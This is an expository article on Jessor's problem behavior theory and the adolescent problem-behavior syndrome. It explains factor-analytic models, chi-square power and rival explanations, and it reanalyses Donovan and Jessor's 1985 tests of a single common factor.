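# Problem behavior theory and the adolescent problem-behavior syndrome: one common factor or several

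## What a syndrome of behaviors is and how factor analysis tests for one

Adolescents who often get drunk are more likely than their classmates to smoke marijuana, to steal or skip school, and to have had sexual intercourse. Problem behavior theory is an explanation of this pattern that the psychologist Richard Jessor and his colleagues at the University of Colorado have developed since the late 1950s. Its best-known claim is that these behaviors form a *problem-behavior syndrome*, meaning that they occur together because they all express one underlying disposition, which Jessor calls unconventionality. Other researchers have fitted several related factors to similar data, and some doubt that a factor found in correlations reveals a cause.

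Researchers generally agree that adolescent problem behaviors tend to occur together. Donovan and Jessor (1985), in *Structure of problem behavior in adolescence and young adulthood*, listed more than a dozen earlier studies in which users of one drug tended to use others, and in which drug use and heavy drinking were associated with delinquency and early intercourse. Only a few of those studies had examined the structure behind the correlations, and they covered only alcohol and drugs. More recently, Björklund, Sivertsson and colleagues (2025), in *Latent classes of substance use and delinquency in a Swedish national sample*, used data on 4,013 randomly selected adolescents to find groups with different combinations of substance misuse and delinquency.

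Richard Jessor and Shirley Jessor gave the standard definition of problem behavior in 1977. It is behavior that conventional society's norms mark as a problem, a source of concern or undesirable, and that usually elicits "some kind of social control response", from a mild reproof to imprisonment. The definition depends on society's reaction, not on any psychological property of the act. Several of the behaviors are also what Jessor (2016), in *The Origins and Development of Problem Behavior Theory*, calls age-graded, meaning that society forbids them to the young and permits or even expects them later. Drinking, for example, is a problem behavior at 14 but usually not at 25. The definition therefore leaves open whether acts that share a social label also share a psychological source.

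Donovan and Jessor took their definition of a syndrome from a 1958 dictionary of psychology: "a set of behaviors believed to have a common cause or basis". This is a stronger claim than saying that the behaviors occur together, which researchers can observe. They have to infer a common cause, and factor analysis has been their main tool for doing so.

### Correlations and the one-factor model

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures go together across people. It is 0 if knowing how often someone drinks does not help predict, by a straight-line rule, how often he steals, and 1 if the one predicts the other perfectly. Correlations between different kinds of problem behavior are usually positive but well below 1, so some heavy drinkers do not steal.

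Factor analysis explains a table of such correlations by means of fewer, unobserved variables. In its simplest form it has one *common factor*, F, on which every adolescent has some position. His score x on a given behavior then has two parts:

x = λF + e

The number λ (lambda) is the behavior's *loading*, which measures how strongly the behavior is related to the factor. The remainder e combines measurement error with influences on this behavior alone, such as a parent's unlocked liquor cabinet in the case of drinking. If all scores are standardized to a variance of 1, the square of the loading is the share of the behavior's variance that the factor explains, and the rest is its *specific variance*.

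The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another. Nothing except the factor can then make two behaviors go together, and the central equation follows:

correlation between behaviors 1 and 2 = λ₁ × λ₂

In an invented example, drinking has a loading of 0.8, marijuana use 0.7, delinquency 0.6 and early intercourse 0.5. Under this equation, drinking must correlate at 0.56 with marijuana use, 0.48 with delinquency and 0.40 with intercourse. Marijuana use must correlate at 0.42 with delinquency and 0.35 with intercourse, and delinquency must correlate at 0.30 with intercourse. Four loadings generate six correlations, so the data can contradict the model in two independent ways (statisticians speak of two degrees of freedom). With only three behaviors, there would be three loadings for three correlations, and one factor would fit almost any set of positive values,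 so a good fit would not be evidence for a common factor.

A one-factor model can fit perfectly and still leave much of the variation in behavior unexplained. In the invented example, the model is exactly true, yet the factor accounts for 64 percent of the variation in drinking, 25 percent in early intercourse, and about 44 percent on average across the four behaviors. The remaining variation, more than half on average, is specific to individual behaviors.

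A one-factor model requires the correlations to match the exact pattern of the products, not just to be positive. When all the correlations are positive, principal component analysis, a related and cruder technique, will always produce one dominant component, as *The Issue of Power in the Identification of "g" with Lower-Order Factors* points out in a discussion of general intelligence. That large first component only redescribes the positive correlations.

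### Four structures that compete to explain the same table

If drinking and marijuana use correlate more strongly with each other than either does with theft, one factor may be too few. A *correlated-factors model* gives each kind of behavior, such as substance use or delinquency, its own factor and allows these factors to correlate. A *second-order model* adds a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the specific factors and affects each behavior only through the factor for its kind. In a *bifactor model*, each behavior depends directly on the general factor and also on a specific factor that is uncorrelated with it.

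| Structure | Correlation between two behaviors of the same kind | Correlation between two behaviors of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Product of their loadings | Product of their loadings; kind makes no difference |
| Correlated factors | Product of their loadings | The same product, times the correlation between the two factors |
| Second-order factor above specific factors | Product of their loadings | The same product, times the product of the two factors' loadings on the general factor |
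| General factor beside specific factors | Product of general loadings plus product of specific loadings | Product of general loadings only |

The invented loadings show the difference between the first two rows. Suppose that drinking and marijuana use belong to one factor, delinquency and early intercourse belong to another, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The correlations within each pair stay at 0.56 and 0.30, but the four correlations across the pairs fall by half, to between about 0.18 and 0.24. No set of four loadings on one factor can reproduce these six correlations, although all six are positive and a casual reader of the table might still see a syndrome in it.

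Real data can show the same kind of gap. Reitz, Deković and Meijer (2005), in *The Structure and Stability of Externalizing and Internalizing Problem Behavior*, gave questionnaires to 650 Dutch adolescents, most of them 13 or 14 years old. School misconduct correlated at 0.57 to 0.63 with delinquency and aggression, but only at 0.19 to 0.25 with anxiety, withdrawal and bodily complaints. Among the girls in the first survey, anxiety and withdrawal correlated with each other at 0.71. A single factor does not fit this pattern, because loadings low enough to explain their weak correlations with school misconduct would also make them correlate weakly with each other.

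The models that contain both general and specific factors are much harder to tell apart. A second-order factor adds a testable restriction to the correlated-factors model only if there are at least four specific factors. With three, the two models always fit equally well. In the second-order model, the general factor affects drinking and marijuana use only through a substance-use factor, so the ratio of general to specific influence must be the same for both behaviors. The bifactor model drops this requirement, but the difference is hard to detect with noisy questionnaires. Van Bork and colleagues, in an article on the structure of psychopathology, warn that research in favor of general factors mostly compares models that are nearly indistinguishable statistically but radically different in meaning. Sampling error can then determine which model fits best and therefore which theory a researcher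 accepts.

### The chi-square test and later measures of fit

Observed correlations never match the predicted ones exactly, because any sample of adolescents differs a little from the population. Researchers use the chi-square test of fit to judge whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. A computer program finds the loadings that bring the predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. It then summarizes the remaining mismatch as a single number and multiplies it by the sample size minus one. If the model is true and the sample is reasonably large, the result follows a known distribution. With two degrees of freedom, a true one-factor model gives a value above 5.99 in only 5 samples out of 100, and by convention researchers reject the model when the value is that high.

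In most experiments, investigators hope for a significant result because it counts against the hypothesis of no effect, but in this test it counts against their own model. A nonsignificant result means only that the one-factor model was not rejected. The data may be just as compatible with two factors.

Failing to reject a model is stronger evidence for it when the test had more power, meaning a better chance of detecting an error. Suppose a one-factor model is somewhat wrong and the mismatch number is 0.02. In a sample of 101 adolescents, the chi-square value is 2.0, below the cutoff of 5.99, so the model is not rejected. In a sample of 1,001, the same mismatch gives 20, and the model is rejected. If the model were wrong by exactly this amount in the whole population, studies with about 100 participants would reject it less than a quarter of the time, and studies with 1,000 nearly always.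 A small study will therefore often fail to reject a false model, and a very large one will reject a model for deviations too small to matter. Both problems matter for Donovan and Jessor's 1985 finding that one common factor was enough, which rested on chi-square tests in small groups.

Statisticians dissatisfied with the chi-square test devised indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline model in which the behaviors are uncorrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) estimates the misfit per degree of freedom after allowing for sampling error, and lower values are better. Reitz and colleagues accepted models with a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.07, but these thresholds are conventions, and other authors use different ones. The same study also used a more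 informative procedure, which is to fit rival models to the same data and test whether the extra factors reduce the chi-square value by more than chance would.

### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

These tests compare how well different models fit the data. Even if a single-factor model passed every test in a large sample, against every rival in the table, it would not follow that a single cause, either within adolescents or in their surroundings, produces all the behaviors.

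The objection is about as old as factor analysis. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who invented the method, had noticed that the columns in a table of correlations between mental tests tended to be proportional to one another. In the invented example above, for instance, the correlations of drinking and marijuana use with each of the other two behaviors are in the ratio of 8 to 7. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and held that only a general factor could produce it. Godfrey Thomson replied in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that Spearman had tacitly assumed that narrower factors do not overlap. If one factor affects tests a, b and c, and another affects c, d and e, then both affect test c. From such overlaps Thomson could build an excellent hierarchy without a general factor.

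His later version of the argument replaces the overlapping factors with many small causes. For example, adolescents might be subject to 100 independent minor influences, such as an older brother who buys beer, a late curfew or a dull school. Drinking depends on a random 64 of them, marijuana use on 49, delinquency on 36 and early intercourse on 25, always in the same direction and with equal weight. The correlation between two behaviors is then the number of influences they share, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. Drinking and marijuana use share 31.4 influences on average, and 31.4 divided by 56 is 0.56. On average, all six correlations are the same as they were under one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Yet only about three of the 100 influences affect all four behaviors. The "common factor" in this population is a rough count of the influences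 present in an adolescent's life, and a prevention program would gain little by targeting any one of them.

Not all historians of the dispute side with Thomson. *A gaggle of g's* describes it as a barrage of criticism from Thomson and his supporters rather than a debate, with the same argument repeated because Thomson considered it decisive, rightly or wrongly. On the statistical point, however, *Measuring mental capacity* makes a modern comparison and finds that Thomson's and Spearman's models fit test scores equally well, though they differ radically in what they imply about the brain. This equal fit gives no more reason to believe in a hundred small causes than in one large one.

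Behaviors can also correlate because they promote one another. A boy who drinks at parties may meet people who sell marijuana, then start skipping school with the friends he smokes it with. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, applies this idea to mental abilities. In their model, cognitive processes benefit one another as they develop, and these benefits alone produce positive correlations among all the tests. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) concludes that a general factor can arise from a densely connected network without being "real". For yes-or-no measures, such as whether a respondent has ever used marijuana, *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) proves that standard models of a hidden common cause, of direct links between the behaviors, and of selection on a shared effect are mathematically equivalent.

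Any study of adolescents in treatment has to account for selection on a shared effect. Young people with two problems are more likely to need therapy than those with one, so a larger share of adolescents in a clinic will have both problems than in the general population. Reitz and colleagues cite this effect, known as Berkson's bias, as one reason why estimates of co-occurrence differ so much between studies. The questionnaire can also create correlations. If some respondents admit to everything and others to nothing, this difference in candor will raise the correlations among all the behaviors on the form. This is *common-method variance*, and a factor analysis of one questionnaire cannot separate it from unconventionality.

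Correlations measured at one time cannot distinguish between these mechanisms, but the mechanisms imply different patterns over time. If a shared disposition fully explains the correlations, starting one behavior should not affect the others once that disposition is taken into account, whereas it should if the behaviors promote one another. Allen, Leadbeater and Aber (1994), in *The Development of Problem Behavior Syndromes in At-Risk Adolescents*, aimed to compare the two explanations by assessing 216 adolescents twice, 6 to 12 months apart, and looking for both common predictors and links from one behavior to another. Research summarized in Public Health Post's *Sex and Drugs* found evidence of both mechanisms. Adolescents' use of alcohol or drugs rose slightly after they first had sex, even after the researchers accounted for each person's general propensity. But most of the association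 arose because both behaviors increase with age and some young people are more inclined to both.

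## 1958 to 1977: how Jessor's theory arose and what it claims

In 1958 Jessor was a clinical psychologist who ran studies on college sophomores and laboratory rats, and he had begun to doubt that he was learning much of importance from either. That year he helped write a grant application to the National Institute of Mental Health for a study of alcohol abuse among Native Americans in a small rural community in southern Colorado. The institute awarded $300,000 over five years. Jessor recalls two early decisions that turned a study of drinking into a more general theory. The first was to compare Native Americans with the community's long-settled Hispanic families and its whites, known locally as Anglos, to see whether the causes of Native American drinking were peculiar to them. The second was to measure other kinds of norm-breaking, because heavy drinkers tended to engage in them too, and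 some seemed to serve the same purposes as drinking.

### The Tri-Ethnic Community Study

Jessor, Graves and colleagues (1968) assumed that people learn deviant behavior in the same way as any other behavior and use it to reach goals. In their view, people turn to it when they see little chance of getting what they want in approved ways.

The team divided the social environment into three structures. The *opportunity structure* is people's access to valued goals by legitimate means, and poor access pressures them to try illegitimate ones. The *normative structure* is the extent to which a group agrees about proper conduct. Norms restrain people less when agreement is weak, which the team called anomie, following the sociologist Robert Merton. The *social control structure* covers the sanctions that family, church and other groups impose, and people's exposure to others from whom they could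 learn deviance. Each structure has a counterpart in personality: what a person expects to achieve, whether he feels alienated, and how strongly he disapproves of transgression. The emphasis on expectations came from Julian Rotter, Jessor's doctoral teacher, whose social learning theory explains behavior by what people value and what they expect to get. The team used the environmental variables to explain why one group drank more than another, and the personality variables to explain why two people in the same position behaved differently.

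Three studies tested the scheme. For one, interviewers questioned a random sample of adults aged 20 to 65, stratified by sex and ethnic group, and the team searched court records for the adults' names. For another, the team collected questionnaires, interviews, teachers' ratings and classmates' judgments of one another in the high school. For the third, it interviewed the students' mothers about how they rewarded and controlled their children.

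The comparison between the two minorities was the most informative. Native Americans had somewhat better opportunities than Hispanic residents, at least in socioeconomic status, so if pressure alone explained deviance, they should have shown less of it. Instead, they had the highest rate of the three groups. Anglos had the lowest, and the Hispanic rate was much closer to theirs. Jessor and colleagues attributed the difference to controls. The Catholic Church, the family and informal groups tied Hispanic residents to people who rewarded conformity, whereas Native Americans had weaker ties and agreed less about norms. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the order of only three groups, and the team worked out part of its account of social controls after collecting the data.

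The theory also had to predict differences between individuals. Single measures generally correlated only weakly or moderately with deviance and drinking, so the team split each measure into high and low and classified participants by their combination of scores. Combinations of environmental and personal measures tended to predict best among both adults and students, but they predicted poorly within the Native American group. The interviewers were not Native American, which may have made the answers less reliable, and deviance was so common in the group that there were few differences to explain.

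Jessor and colleagues rejected the view that drunkenness was an inherently Native American trait. They argued that if Anglos lived in the same situation, their rates of deviance should rise markedly. They also conceded that they could not predict which form deviance would take, for example why one frustrated person turns to crime and another to alcohol. This matters for the later dispute about factors, because a theory of deviance in general can explain what different behaviors share but not the variance specific to each.

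### The three systems of the 1977 theory

The Tri-Ethnic data came from a single point in time, so they could not show whether weak controls preceded deviance or followed from it. *A final perspective* (Jessor & Jessor, 1977) draws conclusions from a second project, in which middle-school and college students in a mostly white, middle-class university town in Colorado filled out yearly questionnaires. Because income and ethnicity varied little there, Jessor and Shirley Jessor, a developmental psychologist, replaced the objective social structure with the *perceived environment*, meaning parents and friends as the adolescent sees them.

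The revised theory has three systems. The table lists their main variables in the direction that makes problem behavior more likely.

| System | Structure | Variables that indicate greater proneness |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Motivational instigation | Low value on academic achievement; high value on independence; independence valued above achievement; low expectations of attaining either goal |
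| Personality | Personal beliefs | Social criticism; alienation; low self-esteem; belief that luck or other people control one's life |
| Personality | Personal controls | Tolerance of deviance; low religiosity; more reasons for problem behavior than against it |
| Perceived environment | Distal | Low parental support and control; low control by friends; conflict between parents' and friends' expectations; more influence from friends than from parents |
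| Perceived environment | Proximal | Little parental disapproval of problem behavior; friends who approve of it; friends who engage in it |
| Behavior | Problem behavior | Involvement in problem behaviors other than the one to be explained |
| Behavior | Conventional behavior | Low church attendance; low academic achievement |

Some of these variables have no obvious connection with misconduct. The theory includes low self-esteem because an adolescent who thinks little of himself has less to lose by getting into trouble. Social criticism, a rejection of society's values and practices, weakens the authority of society's rules.

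A *proximal* variable refers directly to the behavior it predicts, whereas a *distal* variable is connected to that behavior only through the theory. In *Adolescent problem drinking*, Jessor (1986) gives having friends who get drunk as an example of a proximal predictor of problem drinking, and having friends who expect good grades as an example of a distal one. Proximal variables usually predict better, but distal ones provide a more interesting test of the theory, because without it there would be little reason to expect them to predict drinking.

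Within each system, *instigations* push an adolescent toward problem behavior and *controls* hold him back. The balance between them is his *proneness*, the likelihood that he will engage in such behavior. A girl who wants independence and expects to fail at school may be no more prone than a contented classmate if she is also devout and her parents are strict. The Tri-Ethnic team had similarly attributed the Hispanic residents' modest deviance rate to strong pressures offset by strong controls.

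In the statistical analyses, proneness took the form of a weighted sum:

predicted problem behavior = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an adolescent's standardized score on one variable, and each b is a weight. A computer program chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the behavior the students report. The correlation between predictions and reports is the *multiple correlation*, R, and its square is the share of variance the variables explain together.

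A sum of this kind implies that strict parents reduce problem behavior by the same amount whether a girl has many drinking friends or none. But the Jessors believed that behavior arises from an interaction of person and environment, and they acknowledged that an additive method might not be the best way to test this. A later version of the theory, based on risk and protective factors, explicitly includes such interactions.

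### What problem behavior does for an adolescent

Jessor sees problem behavior as purposeful, and usually not as irrational or a sign of mental illness. A student may have intercourse early to assert independence from parents, share a joint to show solidarity with friends, or get drunk to cope with failure or anxiety. During the Vietnam War, drug use could also signal opposition to conventional society.

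Shared purposes are a reason to expect a syndrome. If drinking, marijuana use and early intercourse can all demonstrate independence, an adolescent who badly wants independence should be more inclined toward each. But behaviors that serve the same purpose can also replace each other. A student who relieves his anxiety with marijuana has less need to get drunk to relieve it, so the two behaviors could correlate weakly or even negatively. Correlations will be positive only if adolescents' differences in instigation and control outweigh this substitution.

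Problem behavior can also be a way to claim maturity. Whether drinking and sexual intercourse are acceptable depends on age, so an adolescent who starts early can show that he is no longer a child. Jessor and Jessor introduced the concept of *transition proneness*, a readiness to move from a less mature to a more mature status. They reasoned that because starting early breaks an age norm, the variables that predict other problem behavior should also predict how early an adolescent first drinks or has intercourse.

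The researchers tested this prediction with the yearly questionnaires. For students who did not yet drink in 1969, they used that year's answers to predict when drinking would begin over the next three years. The multiple correlation was 0.47 for boys and 0.37 for girls, which corresponds to about 22 and 14 percent of the variance. As expected, the value that students placed on academic achievement in 1969 was lowest among those who already drank, higher the later drinking began, and highest among those still abstaining in 1972. Drinking could not have caused attitudes that students reported before they had ever drunk, but some other influence, such as early puberty, might have affected both.

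Sexual experience went with a similar profile. *The Transition to Sexual Intercourse Experience* reports that, when compared at a single point in time, nonvirgins valued independence more and achievement less than virgins did. They were also more critical of society, more tolerant of deviance and more likely to have friends who modeled deviance.

As students in the high school sample grew older, their average scores moved toward greater proneness. They came to value achievement less and independence more, became more tolerant of deviance, and reported weaker parental controls and more friends who drank. Over the same years, marijuana use and delinquent behavior increased and church attendance fell. Jessor counts these parallel trends as indirect support for the theory, but the support is weak because many things change during adolescence without causing one another. The trends do fit his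 view that much problem behavior is part of normal development, and that proneness often means only that an adolescent is ahead of others the same age.

### How much the variables explained

Taken together, the theory's variables explained about half the variance in an index of problem drinking, marijuana use, sexual experience, protest activism and general deviance. Their separate contributions were very unequal. The following multiple correlations are for the same index:

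| Predictors | High school boys | High school girls | College men | College women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Perceived environment, distal | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Perceived environment, proximal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

In high school, the proximal environment accounted for about 48 percent of the variance, personality for about a third, and the distal environment for 13 to 15 percent. In college, personality explained only 8 percent among men and 17 percent among women.

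The highest figures are the least informative about an underlying disposition. A boy who reports that his friends smoke marijuana and approve of it probably smokes it himself, but this does not explain why. He may have learned it from them or chosen them because they already used it, and he may also overestimate how much they resemble him. Psychologists were then arguing over whether personality or the situation matters more for behavior. Jessor and Jessor used the contrast between proximal and distal variables to point out that either could appear to matter more in these data, depending on which environmental variables one compared with personality.

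A national survey of 13,000 high school students, which included many of the same measures, found correlations broadly similar to those in the Jessors' high school sample from one Colorado town. The multiple correlations for marijuana involvement were 0.74 for boys and 0.75 for girls in the national survey, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 in the Jessors' sample. For problem drinking, they were 0.59 for boys and 0.60 for girls nationally, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 locally. Both projects relied on questionnaires, however, so their agreement does not rule out common-method variance.

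Self-esteem, alienation and beliefs about who controls one's life had no consistent relation to behavior, and a measure of those control beliefs had already failed in the Tri-Ethnic study. The most consistent personality predictors were tolerance of deviance, criticism of society, and a preference for independence over achievement. Jessor and Jessor interpreted these three as a pattern of unconventionality, which became their name for the supposed common disposition. Tolerance of deviance is itself an attitude toward misconduct, so its correlation with misconduct is not very surprising.

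The Jessors also tried to establish whether tolerance of deviance came before marijuana involvement. They compared the correlation between tolerance in one year and involvement in a later year with the correlation between involvement in the earlier year and tolerance in the later one. For both sexes, the first correlation was larger in all three comparisons. Such differences can arise merely because one measure is more stable or reliable than the other, and the Jessors did not claim to have shown causal influence.

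### The correlational case for a syndrome

The 1977 case for a problem-behavior syndrome rested on three patterns of correlation. One was that students who engaged in one problem behavior were more likely to engage in others. Among the high school students in 1972, 79 percent of boys classified as problem drinkers had used marijuana, compared with 31 percent of boys who drank without such problems. For girls the figures were 80 and 42 percent. Abstainers rarely engaged in any problem behavior, and Jessor and Jessor described the start of drinking as a kind of watershed. But protest activism tended not to go with the other behaviors, and the associations were much weaker in college than in high school.

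Problem behavior also correlated negatively with church attendance and school performance. This helps to rule out an artifact in which some students simply gave high answers to every question about frequency. Those students would report more drunkenness and more churchgoing, which would make the correlation positive. It doesn't rule out a bias toward respectable answers, since a student who wants to look good may understate his drinking and overstate his church attendance.

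School grades fitted the scheme badly in another way, because they were not correlated with church attendance. Under a one-factor model, two behaviors with negative loadings on unconventionality should correlate positively, because their correlation is the product of their loadings. But two loadings of −0.3 imply a correlation of only 0.09, which a study of this size could easily miss. Jessor and Jessor suggested that grades also depend on ability and on grading practices that change from year to year, which would make grades a poor measure of conventionality.

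The remaining pattern was that the different problem behaviors had similar correlates in personality and in the perceived environment. Students who valued independence, tolerated deviance and had deviant friends were more likely to drink heavily, use marijuana and have intercourse. This is closer to what a common basis would produce, because it connects the behaviors to something other than one another. The one-factor model makes a more exact prediction, though. If religiosity, for instance, is related to the behaviors only through the common factor F, then for any behavior with loading λ:

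correlation of religiosity with the behavior = λ × correlation of religiosity with F

If religiosity correlates at −0.5 with the factor, a behavior with a loading of 0.8 should correlate with religiosity at −0.40, and one with a loading of 0.5 at −0.25. Two or three correlated factors would also produce similar correlates in the looser sense, with the same sign and roughly the same order of importance across behaviors. Donovan and Jessor later acknowledged that no one had yet tested the single-factor idea in these data with anything more rigorous than correlations between pairs of variables.

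### The objection that "problem" depends on norms and age

A category defined by society's reaction might have no psychological unity, and the behaviors in it could change with the adolescent's age, the community or the decade. Jessor raises this difficulty, and it influenced his choice of words. In the Tri-Ethnic study he had written of deviance, but a boy who drinks because all his friends do is conforming to their norms while violating his parents'. The term "problem behavior" specifies that the relevant norms are those of the larger, conventional society. The Jessors also applied it only to acts, not to people, because the same adolescent may both get drunk and go to church.

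They explained some of their results by differences in norms. The theory predicted behavior less well in college, where drinking and intercourse are more common and peers accept them more readily. It worked slightly better for girls than for boys, perhaps because society saw the same conduct as a greater transgression in a girl. On this explanation, unconventionality matters more where the behavior violates a stronger norm. But the samples also differed in other ways. College students, for example, are a selected group, which could weaken the correlations even if norms were the same.

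Change over time raised the same problem. By 1977, attitudes toward marijuana and premarital sex had become more permissive, and some places had decriminalized marijuana. Jessor and Jessor argued that particular behaviors might lose their meaning and no longer be suitable measures, but that the theory's general processes, such as the balance of instigation and control, should remain much the same.

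If this reply is right, then as a community comes to accept marijuana, unconventionality should predict marijuana use less well, and marijuana use should correlate less with theft. To test this, researchers would have to measure the norms separately from the behavior. The Jessors listed the lack of any direct measure of age norms among the main limitations of their study. Without such a measure, anyone who finds that a behavior no longer belongs to the syndrome can always say that the norm must have changed.

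## 1985 to 1988: the tests that found one common factor

In 1985 Donovan and Jessor tested whether a single factor could account for all the correlations among the problem behaviors. They ran 24 main chi-square tests in three studies, and the one-factor model passed 23 of them. Even if the model were exactly true, chance alone would produce about one rejection in 24 tests. But the test is easier to pass when groups are small, and the factor differed considerably from one group to the next.

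### The Colorado students

The first study reanalyzed the Jessors' two samples. In 1969 the project had drawn 1,126 students at random from three junior high schools, and 589 of them (53 percent) took part with their parents' permission. Of these, 432 filled out all four yearly questionnaires, and 384 were still taking part in 1981. Donovan and Jessor analyzed only these long-term participants and left out the youngest grade, because those students had not been asked about intercourse in 1971. That left 102 boys and 141 girls. The college sample also shrank, from 462 freshmen contacted in 1970 to 84 men and 100 women.

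In the 1969 data, the students who stayed for four years differed little from those who dropped out. But more students were lost at the start, when almost half of those selected never joined, and the comparison doesn't cover them.

Each analysis used four self-report measures. Students reported how often they had been drunk in the past year and how often they had used marijuana in the past six months, both on scales from 0 to 99. High school students reported whether they had ever had intercourse, and college students reported how often they had had it in the past year. The fourth measure was the total score on a 26-item scale of "general deviant behavior", which covered shoplifting, vandalism, lying, truancy, fighting and defiance of parents.

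The table gives each behavior's loading on the single factor, the average share of variance the factor explains, and the chi-square value. With two degrees of freedom, a value above 5.99 counts against the model.

| Group and year | Drunkenness | Marijuana | Intercourse | Deviance scale | Variance explained | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school boys, 1971 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
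| High school boys, 1972 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 38.6% | 0.7 |
| High school girls, 1971 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 29.8% | 3.1 |
| High school girls, 1972 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 27.8% | 2.0 |
| College men, 1972 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 25.0% | 6.2 |
| College men, 1973 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 24.2% | 1.3 |
| College women, 1972 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 24.6% | 2.2 |
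| College women, 1973 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 22.7% | 1.6 |

The high school boys of 1972 show what a good fit looks like. Under one factor, each correlation should equal the product of two loadings:

| Pair of behaviors | Product of loadings | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness and marijuana | 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Drunkenness and intercourse | 0.46 × 0.41 = 0.19 | 0.24 |
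| Drunkenness and deviance | 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Marijuana and intercourse | 0.60 × 0.41 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marijuana and deviance | 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Intercourse and deviance | 0.41 × 0.89 = 0.36 | 0.36 |

The largest gap is 0.05. In a group of 102, chance typically moves correlations of this size by 0.07 to 0.09, so these six correlations can be explained without another factor. However, the factor explains 80 percent of the variance in the deviance scale and only 17 percent in sexual experience. Across the eight analyses, the average variance it explains per behavior ranges from 22.7 to 44.1 percent. More than half of the variation in these behaviors, and about three quarters among the college students, is therefore either measurement error or specific to one behavior.

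The tests rejected the one-factor model only for the college men of 1972. Their loadings implied a correlation of 0.18 between drunkenness and intercourse, but the observed correlation was 0.04.

Some of the passing results mean little, because a one-factor model can fit weak correlations as easily as strong ones. Among the high school girls of 1972, drunkenness and marijuana use correlated at only 0.07. The model's loadings predict 0.10, so the group passes the test, although girls who often got drunk were hardly more likely than others to smoke marijuana often. The problem is clearer among the college men of 1973, for whom intercourse correlated at 0.03 with drunkenness, −0.11 with marijuana use and 0.06 with deviance. Its loading was 0.03, which in effect removed it from the factor. That left three behaviors, and one factor fits almost any three positive correlations.

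### A national sample cut into tenths

Donovan and Jessor's second study used data from the 1978 National Study of Adolescent Drinking, in which 4,918 students at 74 high schools across the United States filled out a questionnaire in class. They analyzed the responses of the 1,208 boys and 1,444 girls in 11th and 12th grade who had answered every relevant question. The measures were cigarettes smoked per day, drunkenness, marijuana use, the number of other illicit drugs ever tried, and a 12-item version of the deviance scale. The survey could not include questions about sex.

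They tested the model on four random subsamples of about 10 percent from each sex, with 105 to 156 students in each, rather than on all these students. The one-factor model passed in all eight subsamples. The chi-square values ranged from 4.4 to 8.2, below the cutoff of 11.07 for five degrees of freedom, and the factor explained 33.5 to 51.9 percent of the variance. These shares are higher than in the first study, which isn't surprising when four of the five measures concern drinking, smoking and drugs.

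Donovan and Jessor took the result to show that the model holds for adolescents of very different social and ethnic backgrounds, and that the syndrome was not a product of the counterculture around 1970. The first conclusion has weaker support, because the national sample was 72 percent white and they tested the model within each sex but not within any ethnic group.

Their reason for the subsampling was that large samples often reject a model over trivial discrepancies. The price was lower power. Jak, Jorgensen and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical power calculations for structural equation modeling*, explain that the expected chi-square value of a wrong model has two parts:

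expected chi-square = degrees of freedom + sample size × misfit in the population

Cutting a sample to a tenth of its size leaves the part of the fit statistic due to sampling error unchanged, but reduces the part due to errors in the model to a tenth. By doing this, Donovan and Jessor made the test less likely to detect serious errors in their model as well as trivial ones.

The formula also shows roughly how wrong the model could be and still pass. In the earlier invented example, two factors correlate at 0.5, so a one-factor model is wrong, but a test on 102 boys would reject it only about 57 percent of the time. In the national subsamples, the test would have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the model only if its RMSEA were at least about 0.14, twice the limit that Reitz and colleagues set.

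The chi-square values that passed may also show a slight misfit. If one factor were exactly right, the values should average the number of degrees of freedom. The eight national values average 6.1, where 5 is expected. The sixteen values from the Colorado samples, including eight from the third study, average 2.9, where 2 is expected. The excess is small, and the Colorado tests are not independent because the same people supplied four years of data, so it would be wrong to combine the values into one formal rejection.

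### The full sample of 1,208 boys

Donovan and Jessor published the correlations for the whole national sample, which makes it possible to run the test they avoided. The calculations below are new and use their published table.

Any four behaviors can be split into two pairs in three ways. Under one factor, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the same number, because every split brings in each of the four loadings once. The difference between two such products is called a *tetrad*, and Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, show that one factor requires all the tetrads to be zero. For the boys' drunkenness, marijuana use, other illicit drug use and deviance, the products are:

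- drunkenness with marijuana, times other drugs with deviance: 0.59 × 0.36 = 0.21
- drunkenness with other drugs, times marijuana with deviance: 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18
- drunkenness with deviance, times marijuana with other drugs: 0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27

The largest and smallest differ by 0.087 before rounding. Drton and colleagues' formula for the chance variation of a tetrad gives a standard error of about 0.015 in a sample of 1,208, so the gap is 5.9 standard errors from zero. In a sample of 121, the standard error is about 0.047 and the same gap is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which measures of drunkenness and drug use rarely have, so the true standard error is probably larger. It would have to be three times as large before the gap in the full sample was no longer statistically significant.

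Fitting one factor to these four behaviors gives a chi-square of about 38 with two degrees of freedom, far above the 5.99 cutoff for rejecting the model at the 5 percent level. With a tenth of the sample, the expected chi-square would be about 5.6, so the model would escape rejection more often than not.

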